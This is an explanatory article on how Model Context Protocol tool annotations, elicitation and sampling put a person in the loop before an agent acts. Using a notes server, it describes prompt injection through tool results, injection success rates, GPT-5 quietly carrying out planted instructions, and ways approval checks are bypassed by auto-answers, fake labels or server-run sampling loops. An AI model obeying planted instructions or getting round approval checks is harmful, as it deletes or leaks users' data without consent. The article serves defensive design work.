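# Tool annotations and human-approval hooks in agent protocols

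## How a tool call reaches a person

Tool annotations and human-approval hooks are safety features of agent protocols, the shared message formats through which AI applications use outside software. An annotation is a label the tool's maker adds to describe it, for example as read-only or destructive. An approval hook is a point where the software can stop and ask a person to decide. Both exist because AI models now delete files, send messages and move money for their users, sometimes when the users don't want them to. How much protection these features give depends on who wrote the label, which program acts on it, and whether the software asks a person.

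Most of the evidence concerns one protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released it as an open standard on November 25, 2024, to replace separate connectors for every data source with one common format (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Anthropic also supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and Postgres databases. By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP programming libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol release announcement (2026).

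### From the model's choice to the server's action

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is an operation that ordinary software can perform, such as a database query or a file deletion. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only writes a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The application runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either requests another tool or finishes. AWS describes the same arrangement for the models on its Bedrock service.

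A person can approve a tool call before it takes effect because conventional program code always runs between the model's request and the action, and that code can wait for the person's decision. The code doesn't always belong to the application. Anthropic runs it on its own machines for web search and a few other tools, and the application usually receives no notice of those calls until they have finished.

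MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs the model, and Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes it responsible for consent and security policy. A server is a program that offers tools, running on the user's computer or on the internet. A client is the part of the host that communicates with one server over the protocol, so a host with five servers has five clients. By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and each server receives only the information it needs.

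Picture a chat application connected to a notes server with two tools: list_notes returns the titles of the user's notes, and delete_note removes one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, built a server of this kind to test how applications handle deletions. The user types a request to delete the note titled "old draft". With the message names from Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the call then runs as follows:

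1. The client sends the server a tools/list request, usually before the user has typed anything. The server returns its two tools, each with a name, a description in plain language, a schema for the arguments and, if the server's author wrote any, annotations.
2. The host passes these definitions to the model together with the user's message.
3. The model responds with a request for delete_note, with "old draft" as the title.
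4. The client sends the server a tools/call message with that name and that argument.
5. The server removes the note and returns a result.
6. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model reports to the user that the note is gone.

The model may well call list_notes first to check the title, in which case steps 3 to 6 run twice. The only step that can't be undone is step 5, when the tool is delete_note.

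### Where the software can stop and ask

Between steps 3 and 4, the request is still inside the host, which can hold it there and show a prompt to allow or deny delete_note on "old draft". The host's developer controls whether the prompt appears, for which tools, and in what words. The host is also well placed to determine what the user wanted, since it has the conversation. It can display the tool's name, the exact argument and any description the server supplied, but it can't see inside the server to check whether the note is moved to a trash folder or permanently erased.

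Between steps 4 and 5, the server has received the call but has not yet acted on it. Instead of a result, it can return a question for the user, which the host displays. This is called elicitation. The client then sends the original call again with the answer attached. The server's author decides whether to ask and writes the question, and can use facts the host does not have, such as that the note is forty pages long and has no backup. However, the server has no access to the conversation, so it cannot determine whether the user asked for the deletion or the model came up with it.

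The server also depends on the host to deliver the question, and may send one only if the host has declared that it supports elicitation. Otherwise, as Yao and colleagues point out, the server must either go ahead without asking (fail open) or refuse (fail closed), and the specification does not settle which. The answer also comes back through the host, and nothing in it proves that a person gave it. The maintainers' Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026) lists "human-presence attestation", a way to tell an application with a user in front of it from an agent running alone, among the topics under discussion.

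The remaining possibility is a separate web page. In the version that Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes, the server sends an address, the host shows the user which site it belongs to and asks for consent to open it, and the rest happens in the browser between the user and the server. The host receives neither the user's input nor a direct report of the outcome. The designers had passwords, payments and account authorizations in mind, where the purpose is to keep the host out, but a page can also show the question "Delete this note?". A server can also run an approval page without using elicitation, and Yao and colleagues count such a server as able to reach the user from any host. A separate page is the most cumbersome route for the user, who has to leave the application in the middle of a task.

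The host and the server decide separately whether to ask the user to confirm a tool call. The server cannot find out whether the host has already asked, and the tool's definition does not indicate whether the server will ask. A user who wants to delete one note may therefore have to confirm it twice. Worse, if the host's developers leave confirmation to servers and the server's author leaves it to hosts, the note is deleted without the user being asked at all.

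If the server is untrusted, meaning that the host has no independent reason to rely on its honesty or competence, then the annotations, the elicited question and the web page are untrusted too, because the server supplies them. A dishonest notes server can ask permission to "refresh the index" and then delete everything. The server does not control the host's prompt, but it does supply the tool name and description that appear there. The host can add its own record of the exact arguments and of which server will receive them.

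### Why anyone needs to ask

One reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. It works because a model takes in the user's request and the text of a web page, an email or a tool result as one stream of words. In the test by Yao and colleagues, the user asked the agent to list the notes and delete "old draft", but list_notes returned the titles with an added instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Nobody had tampered with the notes server's code. The instruction came in text returned by a read-only tool, and the agent also had access to the destructive tool needed to carry it out.

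The success rate of indirect prompt injection varies widely with the model and the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) found a much higher average, 19.6% of attacked runs when a model judged the results and 15.4% by an automatic check, though some of the models it tested were old and small. In that benchmark, GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions as if they were a normal part of the job, and it finished the user's own task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work got done would often have noticed nothing.

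Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and on a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of injections typed directly into the chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that attacks arriving through tools and outside content, the kind that matter for a notes server, succeeded more often.

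An attacker who can keep trying may well succeed even if each attempt rarely works. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is roughly 63%. Willison (2026), commenting on 6,000 injection attempts that had all failed, granted that training had made the attacks much harder but still advised against any deployment where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

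The other reason to ask the user is that a model can misread an honest request, even when no attacker is involved. If the user has both "old draft" and "old draft, revised", the model may pick the wrong one. If the user asks for help tidying up and means sorting, the model may delete instead. A prompt that shows the title gives the user a chance to catch either mistake, just as it would let the user notice the tax records.

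In both situations, the person contributes knowledge of what they wanted, which the model does not reliably have. That is why Yao and colleagues count a confirmation only if the decision comes from outside the model. Some servers require an extra argument such as confirm=true before they delete anything, but the model can supply that argument itself, and a model that has been persuaded to delete something has no particular reason to withhold it.

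### What MUST and SHOULD mean

The MCP specification uses a few capitalized words to indicate how strongly it requires any of this. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defined these words for documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and MCP uses the same definitions. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks something an implementer may leave out for a valid reason in particular circumstances, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017) later clarified that only the capitalized forms carry these meanings. A lowercase "must" has its ordinary English meaning, so it can still state a rule, but without the defined force.

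The Model Context Protocol recommends human approval of tool calls but does not require it. Its *Tools* page states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and that applications SHOULD present confirmation prompts. A chat application that sends delete_note straight to the server therefore complies with the specification if its makers considered prompts and decided against them. The specification's front page sounds stricter because it states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, not the capitals used for formal requirements. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the user has to consent to each call or can consent once, when connecting the server, to all later calls.

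When a server requests information from the user, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls elicitation, the client MUST make clear which server is asking and MUST offer a way to decline. A client has to meet these requirements to be compliant, but the protocol has no mechanism to enforce them. According to the specification's front page, MCP cannot enforce its consent principles at the protocol level. A tools/call message has no field for the user's approval, so the server receives the same message whether the user read the prompt carefully or never saw one.

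### The revisions that matter

MCP identifies its revisions by date, and the features discussed here arrived one at a time:

- 2024-11-05 is the revision from the protocol's launch that month.
- 2025-03-26 introduced tool annotations, as the change log of the Model Context Protocol (2025) records.
- 2025-06-18 introduced elicitation, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for that date.
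- 2025-11-25 let servers send the user to a web page, a feature that Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for that revision calls URL mode.
- 2026-07-28 made the core of the protocol stateless, which in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) means that every request carries all the protocol information needed to handle it.

The last of these is still current in December 2026. The maintainers had planned a successor for that month, but the Model Context Protocol roadmap now gives March 30, 2027 as the target.

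## What the specification says about behavior hints

Since the 2025-03-26 revision, an MCP server has been able to attach five optional annotation fields to each tool it offers. One is a display title, and the other four are true-or-false statements about what the tool does. The specification calls all five hints. In *MCP Tool Annotations*, a guide last updated in October 2026, Nuri (2025) found the same fields with the same defaults in the latest revision. Several examples below come from the MCP server he maintains for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across clusters of machines.

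### The four hints and their defaults

The definitions are in the schema, the part of the specification that lists every field a message can contain. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, the schema text for the current revision, defines the four behavior hints as follows:

- readOnlyHint: if true, the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- destructiveHint: if true, the tool may make destructive changes. If false, it only adds things. The default is true.
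- idempotentHint: if true, calling the tool again with the same arguments has no additional effect on its environment. The default is false.
- openWorldHint: if true, the tool may interact with an "open world" of external entities. If false, it works within a closed domain. The schema gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as an example of a closed one. The default is true.

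Each hint defaults to the more dangerous of its two values. A host that follows the schema must therefore assume that an unlabeled tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. These defaults cause some unnecessary prompts when a server's author forgets to label a harmless tool, but the opposite defaults could make an unlabeled deletion tool look harmless. The maintainers made the fields optional to make servers easier to write, and many servers have no annotations, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

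The schema states the defaults only in prose, so each host's developers have to implement them. In the official Python library, an omitted hint has the value None, which Python treats as false in an ordinary if-test. If a developer writes "if destructive_hint, then ask", the host will run unlabeled deletion tools without asking. The same mistake is possible with openWorldHint, the other hint that defaults to true. Nuri reports that the code editor VS Code offers a review of an open-world tool's results only if openWorldHint is explicitly true, so it treats a missing hint as false.

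Server-side mistakes do less harm. Version 1 of the Python library accepts misspelled hint names without an error and sends them as unknown fields, which clients don't recognize as hints. If the host applies the defaults, it treats the tool as riskier than the server intended and prompts the user more often.

### How the fields combine

The schema describes destructiveHint and idempotentHint as meaningful only when readOnlyHint is false, because a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything or have additional effects when repeated. The openWorldHint field also applies to read-only tools, since a web search modifies nothing but still brings in text written by strangers. The sixteen possible combinations of the four fields therefore give ten different descriptions, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest.

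readOnlyHint therefore overrides destructiveHint. If an author sets both to true, destructiveHint has no meaning and the tool counts as read-only. A cautious host could treat the contradiction as evidence of a bad label and ask the user for approval anyway, but the schema does not require that.

The hint a host checks affects which tools on Nuri's Kubernetes server it asks about. The configuration he tested had 23 tools, 15 of them read-only. Six others were destructive, such as the tools that delete running programs or uninstall packages. The remaining two, pods_run and helm_install, are additive because they start or install new software. A host that asks before every tool that isn't read-only would ask about all eight, but a host that asks only before destructive ones would let an agent install software on the cluster without a prompt.

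The border between "destructive" and "additive" is also unclear. Nuri takes destructiveHint to cover overwriting as well as deleting, but the documentation of Nuxt, a web framework with its own MCP toolkit, sets it to false for a typical update tool. If an update replaces the text of a note and the server keeps no earlier version, the old text is lost, just as if the user had deleted it. Nuri's reading fits the schema better, since a tool that replaces text does more than add to it.

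### Labels for four tools

The table labels the notes server's two tools, a tool that sends email and one that runs SQL database queries. The last row gives the values a host should assume for a tool with no labels.

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| list_notes | true | no meaning | no meaning | false |
| delete_note | false | true | true | false |
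| send_email | false | false | false | true |
| execute_sql | false | true | false | depends on the database |
| Unlabeled tool | false | true | false | true |

delete_note can be both destructive and idempotent. The first call may do serious harm, but repeating it has no further effect because the note is already gone. Nuri labels his uninstall tool the same way. The idempotent label assumes that a title identifies exactly one note. If the user has two notes called "old draft" and the server deletes the first match, a second call deletes the other note, so idempotentHint should be false.

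Under the literal definitions, send_email is additive because sending a message deletes nothing, so its destructiveHint is false. But the sender can't take back a message the recipient has read, and none of the four hints covers whether an action can be undone. A host that relies on destructiveHint alone will send the email without asking. To prevent this, the host has to ask before using any tool that isn't read-only, or at least any tool that both changes things and reaches the outside world.

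Honest authors could also disagree about the label for list_notes. In the test by Yao and colleagues, the planted instruction arrived through this tool, even though a private collection of notes looks like a closed domain. If the notes can include text pasted from the web or shared by other people, an author would do better to set openWorldHint to true. The Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that "external" could mean outside a company's network or just outside the user's machine, and recommends treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content. Nuri labels his cluster tools open-world but calls this a judgment call, because under OpenAI's guidance for plugins a private workspace isn't open-world just because someone else hosts it.

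A read-only tool can still do harm by revealing secrets, because the hint only concerns changes. One read-only tool on Nuri's server, configuration_view, returns the user's cluster configuration, including credentials. An agent that can also run shell commands could use those credentials to make the changes that a read-only session is meant to prevent.

### One label for every query

The Model Context Protocol specification's page on tools includes an example called execute_sql, which runs queries on a Google database and takes two arguments, a region and the text of the query. The example has no annotations, and good ones would be hard to write because the tool's behavior depends on the query. "SELECT title FROM notes" only reads data, an INSERT command adds a row, and "DELETE FROM notes" empties the table.

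A label can't reflect these differences because it belongs to the tool's definition, not the call. The server sends it in reply to tools/list, before the model has written any query, and the client may keep the list (for five minutes in the specification's sample response). An honest author has to label the tool for the worst query it could run. A host that relies on the label will then ask for approval before every harmless SELECT, with the same warning it would give before a DELETE. If the author instead sets readOnlyHint to true because nearly all queries only read, a query that empties the table will run without an approval prompt.

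The host can see the SQL query before it sends the call, and the specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user first. This helps users who can read SQL. Software can also inspect the query, but the host is then judging the call by its arguments, and the tool's annotation adds little.

Nuri advises splitting such tools into one that reads and one that writes, so that hosts can skip the prompt for the first. The split protects the data only if the server refuses writes through the reading tool, for instance by connecting to the database with a read-only account. The Model Context Protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group reviews proposals for new hints, and its charter includes the question of whether to add annotations determined at runtime, which could in principle describe a single query.

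### The decision each hint informs

For each hint, the maintainers' blog names something a client might do differently:

- If readOnlyHint is true, it can skip the confirmation dialog.
- If destructiveHint is true, it can show a warning before the tool runs.
- If idempotentHint is true, it can safely try again after a failure.
- If openWorldHint is true, it can check the output for untrusted content and record that the session has crossed a trust boundary.

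Whether a call is safe to repeat matters more since the 2026-07-28 revision, which removed clients' ability to resume a broken response stream. Under the Model Context Protocol change log, a client whose connection breaks MUST issue the request again as a new one, and the rule makes no exception for tools that are unsafe to repeat. If the connection fails after the server has sent an email but before the client receives the reply, the client can't tell whether the email went out, and repeating the call may send a second copy. A client could use idempotentHint to decide when not to retry, but none of the clients Nuri checked does so by default.

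A host that follows the defaults already treats an unlabeled tool as destructive, so a label that confirms this adds no information. Only a label that departs from the defaults can change the host's behavior, and every such label suggests less caution by marking the tool as read-only, additive only, safe to repeat, or limited to a closed domain. A dishonest server operator would therefore want to fake these labels.

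### The dispute over a flag nobody can trust

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but asked how a client could act on a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title, but especially those that describe how a tool operates.

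According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the drafters compromised by calling every field a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client's makers decide how far to rely on a particular server's hints. This only partly answers Spahr-Summers's question. A client can use the flag if it has independent grounds to trust the server, as when a company runs its own servers behind a login. His question remains unanswered for someone who has installed an unfamiliar server from the internet, and whether such a label can ever justify skipping an approval prompt is still in dispute.

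Hosmer's position is still in the schema, as a note that clients should never make decisions about tool use based on annotations from untrusted servers. The note also covers the title, which the schema lists among the properties that may not describe the tool faithfully. The maintainers have since taken a milder view, arguing in the blog post that a title is useful even from an untrusted server because the worst outcome is a bad display name. That seems too generous for an approval prompt, where the title may be most of what the user reads before clicking "allow".

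### The rules on labels and on people

The specification's rules on annotations and human confirmation appear in three places and differ in how binding they are. Only capitalized key words have the formal meanings described earlier.

| Where | Rule | Key word |
|---|---|---|
| Tools page | Clients consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers | MUST |
| Schema | Clients never make tool-use decisions based on annotations from untrusted servers | should |
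| Tools page | A person is always able to deny a tool call | SHOULD |
| Tools page | Applications present confirmation prompts for operations | SHOULD |
| Tools page | Clients ask for confirmation on sensitive operations | SHOULD |
| Front page | Hosts obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool | must |

The consent rule in the last row is the oldest. Model Context Protocol (2024) included it in its first revision, before annotations existed. The warning about untrusted annotations came later.

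The only formal MUST in the table requires a client to consider a label untrusted, but it does not specify what the client must then do or avoid doing. The schema's note does specify this, but in lower case. A host that skips the prompt whenever an unknown server sets readOnlyHint to true plainly violates the schema's note. It may also violate the MUST, depending on what "consider" requires, but a tester who can observe only the host's behavior would struggle to tell.

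The rules about human involvement are only recommendations, so a host could discard every annotation, run every tool without asking, and still satisfy the MUST. The Tools page also lets developers choose any interface, since the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". Two of its recommendations differ on when to prompt the user. One calls for prompts for operations in general and the other for prompts on sensitive operations, with no test for which operations are sensitive. A host that follows the narrower recommendation needs a way to identify sensitive calls, and annotations are the obvious candidate, but only if the server is trusted.

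The specification does not define a trusted server. The Model Context Protocol front page and the Tools page both use the term without giving any criterion, such as a signature, an audit or a known operator. A server's name for itself can't serve as one, because the specification warns that these names may not be unique and that clients SHOULD NOT rely on them to tell servers apart. According to the maintainers' blog, most clients simply trust every server that has been installed. A host built that way trusts every server it connects to, so the rule about untrusted annotations never applies.

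Even for a trusted server, the protocol does not check a label against what the tool does or stop a call that contradicts it. A server can set readOnlyHint to true and still delete the user's files. The maintainers advise putting guarantees into controls outside the labels, such as sandboxing and network restrictions. Nuri adds the permissions of the account the server runs under, because a mislabeled tool can't delete anything through an account that lacks permission to delete.

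## How a server asks the user a question or requests model output

A server attaches annotations to its tools before the model chooses one. During a call, the server may need something that the arguments don't contain, such as the user's confirmation, a missing detail, or text that only a language model can write. MCP provides elicitation for questions to the user and sampling for requests to the host's model. Both give a person a chance to step in, but the specification's requirements for the host are stricter for elicitation. The 2026-07-28 revision deprecated sampling, so the maintainers advise against new uses and plan to remove it.

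### Asking with a form

In form mode, the server sends a message explaining why it is asking and a schema describing the answer it expects. The host turns these into a form. Model Context Protocol keeps the schema simple so that hosts can easily display the form. Each field holds text, a number, a yes-or-no value, or a choice from a list. The server can ask for text in a particular format, such as a date or an email address, but it can't nest one group of fields inside another. A server that wants approval to delete twelve notes can offer a list with twelve boxes to tick, but not a table with separate columns for each note's length and last backup.

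The client reports what happened with one of three actions:

- accept: the user submitted the form, and the answers come with it.
- decline: the user explicitly said no.
- cancel: the user dismissed the form without choosing, for example by pressing Escape or clicking outside it.

The specification suggests offering alternatives after a decline and asking again later after a cancel. Neither gives a server permission to delete anything.

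Even an accept doesn't always mean the user approved the deletion. Suppose the form has a checkbox labeled "Delete permanently", and the user leaves it empty and clicks Submit. The client then returns accept with the value false, and a server that checks only the action will delete the note. Default values can also cause accidental deletions. A server can set a default for any field, and clients that support defaults SHOULD fill it in before the user sees the form. The specification doesn't forbid setting this checkbox to true by default, so a user could approve the deletion with one absent-minded click on Submit.

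The client MUST name the server that is asking, let the user decline or cancel, and let the user review and change the answers before sending them. The server writes the message, so without a name on the form, a dishonest weather server could write a question that appears to come from the notes server or the host itself. The host should take the name from its own records, since a server can call itself anything.

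A server MUST NOT use a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. The ban covers secrets that "grant access or authorize transactions", so a server may still ask for a name or an email address. But a server can request a password through an ordinary text field by labelling it that way, and the specification does not require hosts to check for this. The ban therefore relies on server authors to comply. If they don't, the user has to recognize a suspicious request, with the server's name to help, and decline it.

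### Asking on a web page

Forms are unsuitable for secrets because everything the user types passes through the client, which might log it or show it to the model. URL mode keeps secrets in the browser, and servers MUST use it for credentials and payments. A server can also use it to get access to the user's account with another company. The server keeps the credentials it obtains this way and MUST NOT pass them to the client.

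A link from an unfamiliar program is also a classic way to steal a password, so Model Context Protocol has detailed rules for opening one. The client:

- MUST show the user the full address, clearly display its domain, and get explicit consent before opening it.
- MUST NOT fetch the page, or any information about it, in advance.
- MUST open the page in a way that prevents the client and the model from inspecting it or reading what the user types. On an iPhone, Apple's separate Safari view meets this requirement, but a web view that the app controls does not.
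- SHOULD highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that use look-alike letters from other alphabets.

The server MUST NOT put personal information or credentials in the URL. It also MUST NOT send a link that opens an already logged-in session, because a malicious client could use it to impersonate the user.

In URL mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page. If a notes server uses an approval page for deletions, it must wait until the user clicks the button on that page. If it treats `accept` as approval, it will delete the note before the user has approved the deletion.

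The server MUST also verify that the person who opens the page is the person who started the request, typically by checking a login session. The specification describes an attack this prevents, in which Alice asks an honest server to connect an outside account, receives the link, and tricks Bob into opening it. Bob completes the authorization, thinking it is for his own use, and the server stores access to Bob's account under Alice's name. An approval page for deletions needs the same check, or anyone who has the link can approve the deletion.

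Other protocols have copied the two modes or developed very similar ones. Agent Client Protocol (2026) moved its own version of elicitation, which also uses forms and links, to stable status in July 2026.

### One deletion, message by message

In the current revision, a server asks its question in its reply to a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the format. Suppose the user has asked to delete "old draft", and the client has sent a tools/call message for delete_note with the id 1. The message also declares that the client supports elicitation. The server finds that the note is forty pages long and has no backup, so it returns this instead of deleting it:

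```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Delete 'old draft'? It has 40 pages and no backup.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": {
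                "type": "boolean",
                "title": "Delete permanently",
                "default": false
              }
            },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "text-that-only-the-server-understands"
  }
}
```

The value input_required tells the client that the call isn't finished. As far as the protocol is concerned, though, the first request is over, and the server can forget about it. The host shows the form, marked with the server's name, and the user ticks the box and submits it. The client then sends the same tools/call message again under a new id, with the same tool and title, an exact copy of requestState, and the user's answer:

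```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "confirm_delete": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "confirm": true }
    }
  }
}
```

The server reads the answer, deletes the note and returns an ordinary result. If the client had left out the answer, the server could have asked again.

requestState is the server's note to itself. The server may keep no memory between the two calls, and a different machine may handle the second one, so anything it needs to remember has to make the round trip through the client. The client must not read or change this text. The server must nevertheless treat it as though an attacker had written it. If the text affects what the server is willing to do, the server MUST protect it with a cryptographic check and reject any copy that fails.

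To protect against reuse, the specification recommends putting the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request into the protected text. The fingerprint ties the approval to one action. Without it, a faulty or malicious client could show the user a question about "old draft" and then attach the user's approval to a call that deletes "tax records 2025". The recommendation is a SHOULD, so a server can omit the fingerprint and still comply.

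These precautions don't limit an approval to a single use. If the connection breaks after the server has deleted the note, the client has to issue the call again, and the server receives the same approval a second time. A server that needs each approval to work only once MUST enforce this itself. It will probably have to keep a record of used approvals, a kind of memory the new design otherwise makes unnecessary.

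### What changed in July 2026

In earlier revisions, the server sent its question as a separate message, and over the internet this required a connection that stayed open until the user answered. This was awkward for services that spread their traffic over many machines. Supabase, a database hosting company, had wanted to support elicitation but ran its MCP server without stored sessions. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomed the change because the company's tools could now check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

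The change removes one obstacle, but elicitation is still rare. Yao and colleagues found that only 19 of 1,000 server repositories had tools that by default ask before taking a destructive action. Of the 41 hosts they examined, 8 pass such questions to the user by default.

The revision also requires servers to send questions only while working on a request from the client, which earlier versions recommended. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), which introduced the release candidate in May, a user is therefore "never prompted out of nowhere". The message format enforces much of this rule because a server must send its question as a reply to a request. Servers can ask only in response to requests to call a tool, read a resource (such as a file the server offers) or fetch a prompt template. A malicious server can no longer interrupt the user with a fake security alert when the client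 has made no such request.

A server can still ask the user a question once the model calls one of the server's tools, and the user may have had nothing to do with that call. The maintainers acknowledge this when they write that every question traces back to something the user "or their agent" started. If a prompt injection made the agent call `delete_note`, the new rule would still allow the server to ask its question, and only the user's answer could prevent the deletion.

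A server may also ask the same question repeatedly, since it can answer each new attempt with another request for input. The 2025-11-25 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommended that clients limit the rate of elicitation requests, but the current page on elicitation no longer includes that advice. The client can always end the exchange by not repeating the call. A good host would presumably do this after the user declines once or twice, before they give in just to dismiss the form.

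URL mode also became simpler. The server used to be able to notify the client when the user had finished on the web page. That notification was removed, according to the Model Context Protocol change log, and the client now finds out by repeating the original call.

### Did a person answer?

The specification defines `accept` to mean that the user explicitly approved, but the server receives only that word in a message written by the host's software. In the official Python library, a host's developer registers a function to handle questions. Model Context Protocol describes how the library passes each question to this function and then repeats the call. The function can show a form and wait for the user, but it can also immediately return `accept` with `confirm` set to `true`, or pass the question to a language model and return the model's answer.

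A host that answered automatically would break its duty to let the user review the answer and decline. Model Context Protocol's *input_required*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, warns server developers to treat the answers as untrusted. A server can check that an answer fits the schema and that requestState is intact, but an automatic answer passes both checks, so the server has no way to detect it.

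Elicitation is still much better than a confirm=true argument, which a hijacked model can fill in itself. The client returns the answer to an elicitation in a separate field, so the model cannot set the answer as long as the host sends the question to a person. This protects an honest server against a confused or hijacked model, but it fails if the host is careless or dishonest.

A web page gives the server stronger evidence because the server controls the page and can require the user to log in, or even to re-enter their password or tap a physical security key. A plain button is weaker evidence because an agent operating the user's logged-in browser might be able to click it.

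The client's declaration of support is a weaker signal, because it shows only that the host can handle a question, and nobody may be there to read it. Since July 2026, clients have declared their capabilities with every request instead of once per connection. A host could therefore declare elicitation while someone is at the keyboard and leave it out of overnight runs, but the specification does not require this.

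### When the host can't ask

The Model Context Protocol doesn't specify whether a server should proceed or refuse when the client doesn't support elicitation. Its closest requirement is that servers "handle" cases where the user declines or cancels, or where the client fails to process the request.

Server authors have handled this gap in different ways. Yao and colleagues cite a Kubernetes server whose confirmation rules let an action proceed by default if elicitation is unavailable. The makers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but only some hosts gate these calls.

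If a tool returns a question that the client can't handle, the TypeScript library rejects the call with an error that names the missing capability. This protects users if the server always asks. But a server's author can also write code that checks the client's capabilities first and skips the question if the client doesn't support elicitation, and the library doesn't prevent this.

If the server refuses, the user can't delete the note from a host without elicitation, even if the host showed its own prompt a second earlier and the user clicked "allow". Yao and colleagues suggest a new capability that would let a host declare that it obtains human approval itself. Servers could then refuse only when no one has been asked. The server couldn't verify that declaration, just as it can't verify an accept, so the capability would help only with honest hosts. A server can also return a preview of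 what it would delete, without deleting anything. For actions that nobody can undo, refusal or a preview seems the better default, because the user can still delete the note some other way.

### Asking the host's model

Sampling is for servers that need a language model but don't have one. Suppose the notes server also offers a tool called summarize_notes. The server can find the notes, but it can't write a summary, so it asks the host to have its model do so. With both of the reviews that Model Context Protocol recommends, this works as follows:

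1. The server sends the host a prompt, optionally with a system prompt and preferences about the model's cost, speed and intelligence.
2. The host shows the prompt to the user, who can edit it or refuse.
3. The host chooses a model and runs the prompt.
4. The host shows the response to the user, who can again edit it or refuse.
5. The server receives the response and uses it to finish the tool call.

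The server's operator needs no account with a model provider, and the host keeps control over which model runs.

Reviewing the prompt lets users catch instructions that a dishonest server has written for the host's model, and reviewing the response lets them catch private information before it reaches the server. Leaks of private information were a particular worry with the includeContext option, which let a server ask the host to add material from that server or from all connected servers to the prompt. The maintainers were already discouraging its use in the 2025-11-25 revision.

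Human review of sampling requests is only recommended. A person SHOULD be able to deny a request, and the application SHOULD let users view and edit the prompt and review the response. A host that forwards every prompt to its model without showing anyone can still comply. The rules for elicitation are firmer, as the host must name the server and offer a way to decline. This difference is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because the user at least sees an elicitation form, whereas a sampling request can run without the user knowing.

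The 2025-11-25 revision added tool use to sampling, which in effect lets a server run a complete agent on the host's model. The server sends a list of tools along with its prompt, and the model can respond by requesting one of them. The server then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends another sampling request, repeating these steps until the model is done.

The server executes these tools itself, without a tools/call message from the host, so the host's usual approval prompt never appears. The user can stop a bad action only when reviewing the model's response, before the server receives the request to use a tool. If the loop takes five rounds, a host that follows every recommendation will show the user five prompts and five responses. Few people who asked for a summary of their notes will read all ten carefully. The specification recommends that both sides limit the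 number of rounds but doesn't suggest a limit.

### How hosts display a server's prompt

A user who looks at a sampling prompt needs to know that a server wrote it. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) examined Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and the coding assistant Continue, and found that none of these hosts visually distinguished messages that came from sampling. The protocol lets a server label its text with the "user" role, the same role given to messages the user types. Maloyan and Namiot blame the specification as much as the hosts, because it permits this labeling without requiring the host to show where the text came from. They propose tagging each sampling request with the server that sent it.

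The finding gives little indication of what users see in hosts that support sampling, where the problem could arise. Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*, a community-maintained list, doesn't list any of these three hosts as supporting sampling. If the list is right about the versions Maloyan and Namiot examined, the hosts had no marking because they had no sampling prompts to mark. The list does include agents that support sampling, such as goose, fast-agent and Amp, but Maloyan and Namiot did not inspect them.

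### Why the maintainers are dropping sampling

Kurtis Van Gent proposed the deprecation in April 2026, together with that of two unrelated features. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives three reasons for abandoning sampling:

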